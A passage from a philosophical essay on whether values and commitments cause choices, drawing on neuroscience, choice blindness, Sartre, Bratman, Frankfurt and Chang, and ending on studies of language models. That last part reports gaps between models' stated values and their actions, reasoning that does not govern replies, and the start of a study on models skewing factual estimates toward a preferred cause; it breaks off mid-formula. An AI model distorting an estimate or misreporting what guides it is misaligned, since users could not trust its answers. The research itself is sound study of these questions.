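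The readiness potential was clear before the pointless choices. Before the choices that mattered, the average signal was not reliably different from zero. That alone does not show that the signal was absent, and its average size gave only inconclusive or moderate evidence of absence, depending on which stretch of the recording the researchers used as a baseline. They also tested whether the signal sloped downwards over the last second before the key press, a test that does not depend on the baseline. Before choices that mattered, they found evidence they count as conclusive that there was no slope in the group as a whole. Individually, however, five of the eighteen people showed a significant slope before these choices, compared with fourteen before pointless ones.

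Maoz and colleagues explain the difference with a model proposed by Aaron Schurger and his co-workers. When a person has no reason to press one key rather than the other, her brain activity fluctuates randomly until it crosses a threshold, and then she moves. If researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them, they see a steady build-up, even though she had not decided anything when it began. When the choice between charities matters, the difference in how much she values them drives it instead. The model places this process in an unspecified "Region X", away from the area under the electrode.

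So Libet's finding is a poor guide to choices like the nurse's. Her choice still depends on her brain, because Region X is part of it. On this model, her concern for her patients affects her choice because her brain registers what each option is worth to her, as causal theorists say.

The 91% also shows how well people's stated values can predict their choices in good conditions. People rated and chose between the same charities, and they gave up nothing by picking one over the other. Conditions are often worse in ordinary life. Someone may sincerely say that she values her health without having decided whether she will walk to work in the rain. Psychologists have long worried about the gap between what people say and what they do.

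### Defending a view one did not hold

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) raised the more radical worry that people may not stick to what they said a few minutes earlier. They asked 160 people in a park in Sweden to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated topical issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

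The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with some of its statements printed on a paper slip lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be *forbidden* to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be *permitted* to. The experimenter asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed this way.

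People failed to correct just over half of the reversed answers, and 69% of them accepted at least one. By the unanimous judgement of three raters, who read transcripts without knowing the original answers, 53% of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People missed reversals even of strong opinions. The reversals they missed moved their answers by 4.4 points on average, and even among answers at the very ends of the scale, 31% of the reversals went unnoticed. People who said that they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing, but those who were politically active did better when the statements were about current issues.

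But someone may notice a mistake without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people who chose between pictures on a computer and sometimes, after a swap, had to explain a choice they had not made. Pupils widen with surprise, and on average they widened after a swap even when the person said nothing. The researchers later told people about the swaps and asked them to identify the affected trials. Combining their two experiments, they estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. Ten people in the first experiment had reported no swaps, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

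That average combines very different results. People later identified 115 of the 138 colour-photograph swaps they had not reported, but only 20 of the 68 swaps of faces, which the original choice-blindness experiment also used. Grassi and colleagues did not test moral opinions either. Hall and colleagues had tried to allow for people who noticed a change but said nothing. They asked people several times afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, and counted anyone who said so as having corrected the answer. Still, a person in a park who finds her own pen mark beside a statement has good reason to think she misread it, and she may not want to admit to a stranger that she has just argued for something she doesn't believe. The true rate of blindness is probably lower than the published one, though it is unlikely to be zero.

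Hall and colleagues also did not track what the people in the park did afterwards, so the trick may have changed what they said about their values without changing the values themselves. Suppose that someone tricked the nurse into defending the view that nurses should go wherever the pay is best. She might do it fluently and still refuse the other post the next day. Hall and colleagues warn against concluding that opinions are not real because people fail to defend them against a trick. They suggest that the results may partly reflect a healthy openness to the other side of difficult questions.

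### Watson on valuing and wanting

In "Free Agency" (1975), the American philosopher Gary Watson argued that people can want things they do not value at all. One of his examples is a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, though she sees nothing good in doing so. Watson defines a person's values as what she would say makes for a good life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. On his view, she acts freely when her values motivate her action.

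The distinction is a good one, and the experiments give it some support. The patient who keeps selecting a food after eating her fill shows that a person can be moved to choose something that is no longer worth as much to her. But her choices have failed to keep up with her wants, which is not quite Watson's case. In the stimulation experiments, the current changed how strongly the monkeys were drawn to a drink. This doesn't bear on the distinction, because a monkey has no considered view of the good life that could conflict with that attraction.

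Choice blindness is a bigger problem for Watson. The people in the park had as much time as they liked, and they were explaining their moral views to a polite stranger who didn't argue with them. If that counts as a cool moment, some of them expressed contradictory values within a few minutes of it. Watson could reply that they were tricked, and that an opinion about email surveillance is hardly someone's idea of a good life. Both points are fair, but people also reversed their views on whether it is ever permissible to harm the innocent, which is a central moral question. A person's sincere account of her values on one occasion is evidence of what they are, but it can be wrong.

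### Doris on expressing values

In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), the American philosopher John Doris draws the bolder conclusion from experiments like these that people know too little about why they act for agency to depend on accurate reflection. He thinks a person exercises agency when what she does expresses her values, whether or not she realises it. Her values show in what she pursues over long periods and what she gives up for it. The nurse has stayed on the wards for twenty years, so her refusal may well express her devotion to her patients, even if she tells her friends she just couldn't face the paperwork.

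This makes choice blindness much less threatening. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described many experiments in which people gave reasons that could not have been the ones they acted for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, others took this to show that reasons do not cause actions, but Nisbett and Wilson rejected that conclusion. They thought people work out their reasons by interpreting themselves, often correctly. Doris can agree, because a person who misdescribes her value may still be acting on it.

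His account faces a different objection, which he takes seriously. Candidates tend to win some extra votes when they are listed first on the ballot paper, yet hardly any voter would accept "her name was at the top" as a reason to vote for somebody. If such influences always affect choices, perhaps people's behaviour never simply expresses their values, and what looks like devotion or principle is partly the effect of things they would be embarrassed to mention. The research on artworks suggests that the worry extends beyond elections. Where people looked while choosing influenced which picture they picked, in both healthy people and patients.

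Irrelevant influences are always present, but they need not decide the outcome. Suppose being listed first is worth one point to a candidate, and a voter's values favour the candidate listed second by ten points. She would vote for that candidate whatever the order of the names. If her values favoured that candidate by only half a point, the order would decide her vote. The charity experiment fits this picture, since people departed from their ratings in about one in a hundred choices when the ratings were far apart and about one in six when they were close.

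A voter whose values give her little reason to prefer one of two candidates to the other may still be acting on a value. If both want to keep the local hospital open and a third candidate wants to close it, her concern for the hospital explains why she did not choose the third, and the order of names on the ballot explains which of the other two she chose.

This answer leaves Doris with a problem about evidence. In a single case, the voter can't easily tell whether the order of names swayed her, and many small influences might add up to a large one if they all favour the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which morally irrelevant features of a situation affected what people did even though they had obvious moral reasons to act otherwise. It says the experiments support the modest claim that people respond to reasons less than they would like to think,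 and that anything stronger is controversial. Doris is right that a pattern over many years is better evidence of someone's values than her account of one choice. But a pattern can show only that her values usually guide her choices, and can't prove that they did so in a particular case. Doris also still needs her value to be among the causes of what she did, to distinguish an act that expresses the value from one that merely happens to fit it.

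Watson's and Doris's accounts each neglect something the other gets right. People can be strongly drawn to something without valuing it, as Watson argues, and they can act on a value they would describe badly, as Doris argues.

### What the summons view can accept

Defenders of the summons view can accept all of these results. They already have to admit that a value can steer only someone who registers it, and they can say that the orbitofrontal cortex helps people register values. They can argue that making juice seem better with an electric current doesn't show that values are in the brain, just as making someone see light by pressing on their eyeball doesn't show that light is in the brain. They can also welcome the charity experiment, because it suggests that choosing between things of different worth is unlike picking a key at random.

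Damage to one brain region affects both how patients respond to food and how much they give to a suffering stranger. This is a little hard to reconcile with Frankl's view that the search for meaning differs in kind from drives like hunger. But the region is large, and the two functions might be close together in it without having much in common.

The weak currents count more seriously against Hartmann. He thought that after feeling a value, a person is still free to say yes or no to it. In the 2022 experiment, the current did not change the drinks' relative worth to the monkey, but it affected the next step, when the monkey compared them and chose. If something similar is true of people, the step at which Hartmann placed their freedom also depends on the state of the brain. He could answer that monkeys do not grasp values, and that a free decision might need a working brain without being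 determined by it. The experiment does not refute that answer, since the current only shifted the odds of a choice, and no experiment so far has shown that the state of a person's brain is sufficient for what she chooses. But it removes a reason to think that ordinary causes stop at the decision.

Choice blindness counts against the claim that people feel values. Hall and colleagues observe that if people had moral gut feelings about the statements, the reversed ones should have felt wrong to them. Hartmann expected feeling to reveal what is good, and he also took people's awareness of determining themselves as evidence that they are free. If even some of the people in the park sincerely explained why they held a view that they had rejected minutes earlier, then a person can feel that she is speaking for a value when she is defending it only because a glued-on strip of paper reversed the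 statement.

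## What a commitment adds to a choice

The people Hall and colleagues questioned in the park gave their opinions without undertaking to act on them. Someone who resolves to give up gambling goes further, because he tries to settle in advance what he will do. He has made a commitment, which binds him and which he can later keep or break. If commitments steer choices, they might do so as brain states left by past decisions, as continuing obligations on the people who made them, or as both.

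### The gambler at the table

Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely decided never to play again. Yesterday he pictured his own ruin and his relatives' disappointment, and this seemed to rule out gambling for good. Today he approaches the table and his resolution melts away. According to Sartre, the gambler still believes in his resolution and looks to it for help, but he finds only the memory of an idea and a feeling. Remembering that he feared ruin yesterday does not make him afraid today. Unless he makes the resolution again from nothing, it "fails in the mission which I have given it". Sartre, who cited Dostoevsky's letters as evidence, rejected the usual description of this as a struggle in which the sight of the table revives an old urge and the urge wins.

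Sartre compared the gambler to a man on a narrow path above a precipice. The man is horrified at the thought of falling, so he watches for loose stones. But he notices that his horror does not guarantee he will stay away from the edge, since he could throw himself over. In Sartre's view, the gambler is in the same position toward his past as the walker is toward his future.

Someone might object that the gambler feels free only because he doesn't know what is causing his behaviour. Sartre replied that he was describing what it is like to be aware of one's freedom, not trying to prove from that experience that people are free. This is a fair reply, but it means the example can't show that resolutions have no effects. Sartre also chose a man whose resolution was already failing. Many people give up gambling, and some of them presumably walk past a casino without deciding anything.

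The gambler could have asked the casino to ban him. The doorman would then turn him away whether or not he renewed his resolution. But if he would have played given the chance, he has not kept his resolution that evening. To keep it, he has to refrain because of what he resolved. So a commitment is more than a way of controlling one's future behaviour.

It also matters whether the commitment was made to someone else. Suppose the gambler promised his wife that he would stop, and then a blow to the head made him forget the promise. The brain state left by the promise is gone, but his wife can still hold him to it once he recovers, even if she doesn't blame him for gambling in the meantime. If he had only made a private resolution and then completely forgotten it, it is hard to see what would still bind him. This suggests that a promise creates a claim that can outlast any state of the person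 who made it, while a private resolution depends much more on the person's present state of mind.

### Bratman on plans

Davidson originally thought that intending something is just having a suitable desire and belief. Philosophers of action now widely reject this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The nurse may want both posts and believe she could take either, but not yet intend to take one. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are parts of plans and have functions that desires lack.

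Suppose that in March the nurse decides to stay on her ward for the rest of the year. This settles the matter, so she stops comparing the two posts every morning and will reopen the question only if something important changes. Her decision also rules out options that conflict with it. When a friend mentions a cheap flat in the other city, she doesn't consider renting it, because she couldn't live there and keep her present job. She also now has to work out how to carry out her decision, including how to pay for a new boiler on her present salary.

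Bratman thought that people need such plans because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with one another and with their own future selves. On his account, the gambler's plan loses its stability at the table, but most plans are more stable. Causal theorists can accept all this, because a plan is a state the nurse is in that affects what she thinks about and does, much as her present thought of a patient at home does.

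But her decision probably doesn't give her a *reason* to stay. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) gives the example of someone who intends to cut off his thumb at noon. His intention gives him no reason to do it. If it did, people could make any stupid action more reasonable simply by deciding on it. Bratman pressed this objection himself, and philosophers call the mistake "bootstrapping". While the man intends to cut off his thumb, he is inconsistent if he doesn't look for a knife. But he can also remove the inconsistency by giving up the intention, which would be much better.

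A decision can still lead to new reasons indirectly. If the nurse tells the hospital that she is staying, and the hospital turns away someone who wanted her job, she has a new reason to stay. Her reason is that the hospital relied on her, not that she decided. The gambler at the table has as much reason to stop as he had yesterday, and he knows that he may lose his house. But he has lost the settled intention that would have kept him from reopening the question.

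This also suggests that making a commitment is different from judging what you ought to do. *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* argues that commitments of the will cannot consist in endorsing principles about how to act, because people sometimes knowingly act against principles they endorse. The gambler may be certain he ought to go home as he puts his chips on the table.

### Williams and Frankfurt on what people cannot give up

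Bratman's account applies equally to a plan to stay until December and to a lifelong devotion. The English philosopher Bernard Williams was more interested in lifelong devotion. He distinguished desires that people have only on the assumption that they will be alive, such as wanting a tooth filled, from "categorical desires", which give them a reason to go on living. A woman who wants to finish her life's research, for example, wants to stay alive in order to finish it.

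Williams used the example of Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek whom an elixir has kept at 42 for 300 years. Everything has become boring and cold to her, so she refuses to take more of the elixir and dies. Williams thought she had run out of categorical desires. He used the term "ground projects" for the undertakings and attachments that keep people going. They need not be grand, and people may not notice how important one is until they are about to lose it. Unlike Sartre's original project, a ground project need not be chosen, and a person can have more than one.

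Williams concluded that it can be unreasonable to demand that someone give up such a project whenever that would produce slightly better results overall, because he would be giving up his reason for having a future at all. This explains why some commitments do not feel like just one consideration among others, but it does not show that they are worth keeping. Some gamblers may live for the next game, but that doesn't make their resolutions to stop any less sensible.

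Harry Frankfurt thought that caring about something can make certain actions impossible for a person. He had already argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people differ from other agents because they care about which of their desires move them to act. For example, a heroin addict may want the drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt later described a mother who decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she cannot bring herself to do it, although she has found no new reason to keep the child. Frankfurt called this kind of inability volitional necessity.

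Both the mother and the gambler fail to carry out a decision, but we tend to think that her failure shows what she really cares about, while his goes against what he really cares about. Frankfurt explained the difference by saying that the mother does not want to be able to overcome her resistance, whereas an unwilling addict would be glad to overcome his craving. So a person's most recent decision does not always reflect her deepest commitment.

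Sartre would probably have said that the mother could give up the child and is pretending to herself that she cannot. It is hard to be sure whether she is. If she learned that the child would starve at home, she might find that she could do it after all. Perhaps "I cannot" means that none of the considerations she now faces would get her to do it. That is a claim about what her cares would cause her to do in different circumstances, which a causal theorist can accept. Frankfurt's examples are also unusual as commitments, because a person who really cannot give up her child can't be tempted to do it and then resist. Chang allows that some commitments may be necessary in Frankfurt's sense but denies that all are.

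### Chang on creating reasons

Bratman's objection seems to show that nobody can create a reason simply by an act of will. Chang thinks people sometimes can, and that making a commitment consists in doing so. In her example, Harry is in hospital, heavily sedated, with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. If you are only casually involved with him, you may think emptying the bedpan is the nurses' job, but if you have committed yourself to him, you may have a special reason to empty it yourself.

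She distinguishes this kind of commitment from a promise. A promise requires someone else to be aware of it, and usually to rely on it. But people can commit themselves to another person, or to learning the piano, without anybody else knowing.

Chang then argues that such a commitment is not any of the familiar states of mind. It can't be a belief that Harry or the relationship is specially valuable. Two women in the same situation with the same evidence could reasonably differ in whether they commit themselves, but not in how valuable they believe the relationship is. People can also decide to commit themselves, but they can't simply decide to believe something, even if a demon offers them a million dollars to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. A commitment isn't a desire either, because people can't decide to want things, and a man may be committed to his morning exercises on a day when he has no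 desire to do them.

Intentions and policies are more like commitments, because people can decide to have them. But an intention to help Harry doesn't give anyone a reason to help him, for the same reason that the man has no reason to cut off his thumb. Bratman's policies are about which considerations to treat as reasons. Chang objects that if Harry's needs are not already a reason, a policy of treating them as one is a kind of pretence, and if they are already a reason, the policy doesn't explain why.

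Chang herself thinks that committing oneself is more like giving a word a meaning. Suppose a philosophy teacher wants a word for papers that are clearly written, interesting and insightful, so she stipulates that "glig" means this. From then on, that is what the word means when she uses it. In the same way, Chang thinks, a person who commits herself to Harry wills that his needs be a reason for her, and they become a reason.

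Chang thinks that the will can create a new reason only when "given" reasons, which people have independently of their will, have run out. This can happen in two ways. Sometimes neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par". At other times, one option is better, but not by any definite amount.

The nurse's two posts could easily be on a par. One offers patients she knows well, and the other offers more money and a clinic of her own. Suppose that she has compared them carefully and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, then another £200 a year would make the new post the better one, as a single gram tips a balanced pair of scales. But when the clinic adds £200 to its offer, she finds the choice just as hard. Chang's account then gives these results:

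| What her given reasons favour | What committing to her patients does | What she then has most reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither post (they are on a par) | Creates a further reason to stay, which can decide the matter | Stay |
| The new post, but by no definite amount | Creates a further reason to stay, which cannot reverse the balance | Take the new post |
| The new post, by a definite amount | Creates no reason | Take the new post |

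The second and third rows show how Chang can answer the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection to theories on which all reasons come from the will. If willing something were enough to create a reason for it, a Mafioso could make it right to shoot a rival in the kneecaps. Chang can say that the Mafioso's given reasons count against the shooting and that no commitment can change this. She can also avoid Taylor's charge that basic choices are arbitrary if they create all values. The student who had to choose between his mother and the Free French had strong reasons on both sides before he chose, and his commitment could add to the reasons on one side.

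However, some philosophers will deny that the nurse's options are on a par. Perhaps one post is better and she can't tell which, leaving no room for her will to create a reason. It is also unclear why willing should succeed when intending does not. Stipulating that "glig" means something works because what a person means by a word depends partly on how she decides to use it. Whether her patients' needs count in favour of staying seems to depend much less on what the nurse decides. Chang returned to this problem in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, arguing that social practices, general principles, human interests and values all fail to explain how people could create reasons by willing.

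It also matters how easily people can undo a commitment. Chang accepts that an act of will is enough, but says it may still have bad consequences. After years with Harry, you have led him to expect your help, and he will still expect it when your commitment ends. If you committed yourself from afar to Harry Houdini, who is dead, you can stop whenever you like and owe him nothing. Chang also mentions Connie Rosati's point that someone who promised herself to give up smoking may either break her promise or change her mind about whether to hold herself to it.

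Suppose the nurse privately commits herself to her patients at noon. A minute later, before she has told anyone or acted on it, the clinic repeats its offer and she accepts. If she has withdrawn her commitment, on Chang's account the reason it created has gone too, and she has made no mistake. If she is still committed and accepts only because the caller flatters her, she is acting against a reason she still has. So the created reason matters most when someone is being weak, not when she has changed her mind. This is close to Sartre's view that a resolution binds the gambler only as long as he upholds it, although Chang doesn't think the gambler has to make it again from nothing.

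None of this requires the nurse's reason itself to cause her behaviour. On Chang's view, willing creates a reason in the way that stipulating creates a meaning, which is not a causal process. But the willing is also an event in the nurse's mind, presumably occurring through changes in her brain, and it affects what she notices on the ward and what she does about it. Chang's claim is about what the nurse has reason to do, so a causal theorist could accept it and still hold that this reason affects her behaviour only through her present states.

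### Whether plans change behaviour

Psychologists can test whether making a commitment changes what people do, regardless of how it affects their reasons. The best evidence comes from studies of "implementation intentions", the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's term for plans that specify when, where and how a person will act. A gambler who only intends to stop has what Gollwitzer calls a goal intention. He could add an implementation intention by telling himself, "If I come to the street with the casino, I will cross over and telephone my brother."

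In one study that Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) describe, 92% of women who had formed such plans went for cervical cancer screening, compared with 69% of women who had not. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If results follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.65 means the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one.

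Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer later analysed 642 tests and found smaller effects. According to The Behavioral Scientist, the average effect was 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.40. For behaviour alone it was 0.27, which puts the average planner ahead of about 61% of people without a plan. Chou, in *Implementation Intentions*, reports that the 0.27 figure comes from 301 tests and that the researchers found strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often.

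The size of the correction for this bias depends heavily on the method. One method barely changed the overall average, reducing it to 0.35, while a stricter one reduced it to 0.15, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.22. Both figures combine all outcomes, so the true effect on behaviour could be smaller still. Plans probably help, but by much less than the 2006 figure.

The benefit does not seem to come just from wanting the goal more. Gollwitzer (2014), in *Weakness of the will*, notes that strengthening people's intentions makes them only slightly more likely to reach their goals. The 2006 analysis found that a plan makes people quicker to notice the situation it mentions and makes their response more automatic. For example, a woman who has planned to ring the clinic after breakfast reaches for the telephone when she finishes eating.

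This counts against Sartre's claim that a past resolution can help only if the person makes it again from nothing. The woman's earlier decision left her in a state that affects her behaviour at breakfast, so she need not decide again, but she does need to care about the goal. Plans work better for highly motivated people, and *Self-regulatory Problems* lists the strength of the underlying goal among the things that determine how well they work. Sartre was right to the extent that a plan does little for someone who no longer wants to achieve its goal.

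The studies also concern a narrow kind of commitment. Going for a screening test takes one morning, while looking after patients or staying married takes years and may require people to keep changing their plans. *Psychology of Planning* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2025) looks for kinds of planning that make people flexible as well as tenacious, which is closer to what the nurse needs. If a patient wants to be left alone, a nurse who visits him automatically because she planned to is not serving the value that led her to make the plan.

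### Whether a cause can be betrayed

So commitments leave states behind, and these states affect what people do. But perhaps a commitment is also something that no mere cause could be. The most serious argument for this goes as follows:

1. A person can break or betray a commitment.
2. A cause can only operate or fail to operate.
3. So a commitment is not merely a cause.

When the gambler plays despite his resolution, he thinks that he has let himself down, and his family thinks that he has let them down too. If the resolution were just a state that tends to keep him from the table, his playing would show only that this state was too weak, much as an aspirin may fail to cure a headache because the dose was too small or the headache too severe. Rosati's distinction between breaking a promise to oneself and changing one's mind makes the argument stronger. A smoker who breaks her promise and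 one who has changed her mind may light the same cigarette, and in both cases the old resolution has failed to prevent it, but only the smoker who breaks her promise has broken faith with herself.

The causal theorist should reject the second premise. Some causes are states that represent something, and what they represent sets a standard that things can meet or fail. Beliefs, unlike brittleness, can be false, but nobody concludes from this that beliefs have no effects. Anscombe's shopper has "butter" on his list and buys margarine. The list helps to cause what he puts in his basket, and it also makes the margarine a mistake. The argument is like concluding that a banknote is not a piece of paper because a banknote can be forged, while a piece of paper can only tear or burn.

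A function also sets a standard. A heart that stops pumping has failed at what hearts are for, even though it is made entirely of cells that follow the laws of chemistry. The resolution's function is to keep the gambler from playing when he is tempted, so it malfunctions if it fails to stop him. Sartre's remark about the "mission" the gambler gave his resolution fits this reply well.

The reply also explains the difference between the two smokers. The one who has changed her mind no longer intends to abstain, so her smoking does not conflict with any present intention. The other smokes while still intending to abstain. Both are in states that have causes and effects, but only the second acts against the content of her state.

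This defeats the argument as stated, but failing to meet a standard does not by itself betray anyone. A delivery robot that drives to the wrong address has failed by the standard of the address it stored, but it hasn't betrayed anyone. A hired killer who loses his nerve has failed to do what he intended, and he should be glad that he failed. Chang makes a similar point about the rules that define an activity. A torturer can torture well or badly by the standards of torture, but it still makes sense to ask what reason she has to meet them.

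So the causal theorist needs to explain why some of these standards bind the person. The explanation is often fairly ordinary. The gambler's wife turned down a second job because he promised to stop, and now they can't pay the rent. He has wronged her because she relied on him, and the content of his intention alone could not explain that. A private resolution may bind him because there are good reasons to stop gambling, or because he has arranged his life around stopping. If Chang is right, a resolution may sometimes bind him simply because he willed it, although she would not need to say this about gambling, since he already has other reasons to stop.

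A defender of the summons view can fairly say that such claims are not brain states. The wife's claim on the gambler depends on what he said to her and what she did as a result. It still holds if he forgets, just as a borrower who forgets a loan still owes the money. But like a value's call, the claim can affect what he does only if he registers it, for example when his wife finds him at the table and reminds him.

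## Whether an artificial agent can act on values

Few people would expect a delivery robot to be loyal to anyone. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to judge. Their developers train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and then train them on judgments about which answers are better. The trained models can discuss honesty or kindness as fluently as a person can, and their behaviour often fits those values.

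Suppose the hospital gives its patients a chatbot to talk to at night, and a frightened man asks it whether tomorrow's operation is dangerous. It gently tells him the truth, although he would have rated a soothing lie higher. The chatbot has acted in line with honesty, but philosophers will disagree about whether it has acted *on* honesty, much as they disagree about the nurse.

### What each position requires of a machine

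Causal theorists would look inside the chatbot for a state that represents honesty as worth pursuing, and ask whether that state produced the answer. It would not matter that the state was in a computer, because if two nurses can share an attitude while their brains differ, a machine could perhaps share it too. But the state would have to be more than a thermostat's setting, and valuing in Scheffler's full sense would also require emotions. There is no agreed test for whether a chatbot has emotions, so causal theorists who insist on them will have to leave the question open, while others can still look for a kind of valuing that doesn't require them.

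On the summons view, the chatbot would have to register the call of honesty and be free to refuse it. At each step, the chatbot's language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program usually uses a random number to pick one. So the chatbot could have lied to the man even if its training, his question and all its calculations up to that point had been the same. Defenders of the summons view seemed to need this kind of openness for people. But nobody would say that the random number had refused to be honest, so the defenders need to explain what a person does that the random number does not.

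Sehon would ask whether a goal best explains a chatbot's answer. An observer could check, without examining the chatbot's internal workings, whether the answer suited the goal and would have changed if the goal had required a different one. But the goal must also be of value to the chatbot. Anscombe would also require the chatbot to know what it is doing and be able to say why, because she thought this was true of anyone who acts intentionally.

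Researchers who study AI often mean less by "value" than any of these philosophers do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. Most of those papers did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. So a headline about a model's "values" may refer only to which of two answers the model tends to pick.

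### A value or a surface feature

The chatbot might have told the man the truth because it values honesty, or because its training favoured a certain tone that usually went with true answers. Researchers can tell such explanations apart by separating two things that have always occurred together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find out what models learn from a person's choices.

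Researchers showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user had made between AI tools. In each set, the user always preferred one combination, such as a tool that avoids harm and speaks formally, over another, such as a tool that is fair and speaks informally. In this example, the model then had to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding tool that speaks *informally* or a fair tool that speaks *formally*. Predicting the harm-avoiding tool would mean going by the tools' values rather than their manner of speaking.

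Nine models chose according to the value 30% of the time on average, and none reached 50% overall. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and explicitly telling them to choose according to the value raised it only to 33%. They did better with some values than others, reaching 51% for tradition.

These figures are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The user's earlier choices fitted both explanations equally well, so a model that relied on the manner had not made a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to rely on the value. When told which value a user preferred, people made predictions that followed it 91% of the time, but that was an easier task. Models also did well when told which values the options embodied. They had difficulty working out the value from examples,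 which the researchers did not ask people to do.

The models were also predicting someone else's choice, and a swindler may be excellent at predicting what honest people will do. So the benchmark doesn't show that the models act on a value, or even in line with one. It does give a reason to worry about training. If a model learns honesty from examples in which honest answers are also polite and cautious, it may learn the politeness and caution instead, and then tell the truth only when the truth sounds polite and cautious.

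### What models say and what they choose

A more direct approach is to compare a model's stated values with its actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), an early attempt at this, reports substantial gaps between the two in six models. The gaps varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, made a similar comparison for ten models and 47 people. All of them filled in a standard questionnaire about ten values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, tradition and benevolence. They then read real requests for advice from Reddit and chose between four courses of action, each written to express a different value. The researchers correlated the questionnaire scores with how often participants chose the action expressing each value. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people,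 where 0 means no match and 1 a perfect match.

So the models did a little worse than people, and hardly anyone would conclude from 0.41 that people never act on their values. The way the researchers wrote the options may also have kept both figures low. The models' choices correlated almost perfectly with one another and with the average of the people's choices, though individual people differed widely. We would expect this if some options were simply better advice. For example, the option that expresses power may be a bad idea in most family quarrels, so even someone who values power would avoid it.

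When the researchers told four of the models to pick the action that best fitted a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time. When the researchers told them to play a person who strongly holds that value, accuracy fell, by as much as 6.6 percentage points for one model and one value. The researchers interpret this as a failure to act on information the models have. But a person who strongly values achievement does not choose the ambitious option every time, so some of the drop may come from portraying such a person accurately.

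Choosing from a list is also easier than giving advice. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, collected 4,941 requests for advice and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether a reply to each should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of Schwartz's values. GPT-4o then wrote the reply, either at once or after four steps of reasoning, and other models judged which values the reply encouraged. The researchers repeated the experiment with three more models on a sample of about 500 requests. In the table, 1 would mean that every reply matched what the model had said:

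| Model | Reply at once | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

When the models reasoned before replying, the match got slightly worse in three of the four. Rakshit and colleagues got better results by rewriting the finished reply than by correcting the reasoning. They call this pseudo-deliberation, because the reasoning includes the right values but doesn't control the reply. Sartre similarly thought that people have already decided by the time they deliberate.

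The scores are low partly because the researchers counted a reply that did not mention a value as neutral about it. If GPT-4o answered that security should be encouraged and then wrote three helpful sentences about apologising to a sister without mentioning security, its score for security fell.

None of this settles whether the models were acting on values. A model could say that it values benevolence and choose the benevolent option because both sound good, so its choice would match the value without being guided by it. A mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices also proves little, since the experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can misreport their values too.

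### When something is at stake

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied the values Claude expresses in conversations with real users. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required significant interpretation. They used a Claude model to label the values Claude expressed, and found 3,307. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. The values depended heavily on the topic. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up when people asked about relationships, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. In 3% of the conversations, Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted.

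The researchers counted as a value any normative consideration that *appears* to influence an answer, and said they judged this from patterns in the answers. Their study is therefore about acting in line with values rather than acting on them. A reader could label a hospital leaflet "patient wellbeing" just as accurately. Unlike a leaflet, Claude adapts to its reader, but a model could do that by learning which considerations people usually mention on which topics. Testing whether a value makes a difference requires changing what the value favours while keeping everything else the same.

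Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, did exactly this. They asked models for their most accurate estimate of some odd quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend: if the estimate came out above a certain threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In a second version, the good cause got the money if the estimate was *not* above the threshold. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet, so a model that ignored the bet should have landed on the good side half the time. The researchers defined the bias as

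2(p − 0.5),

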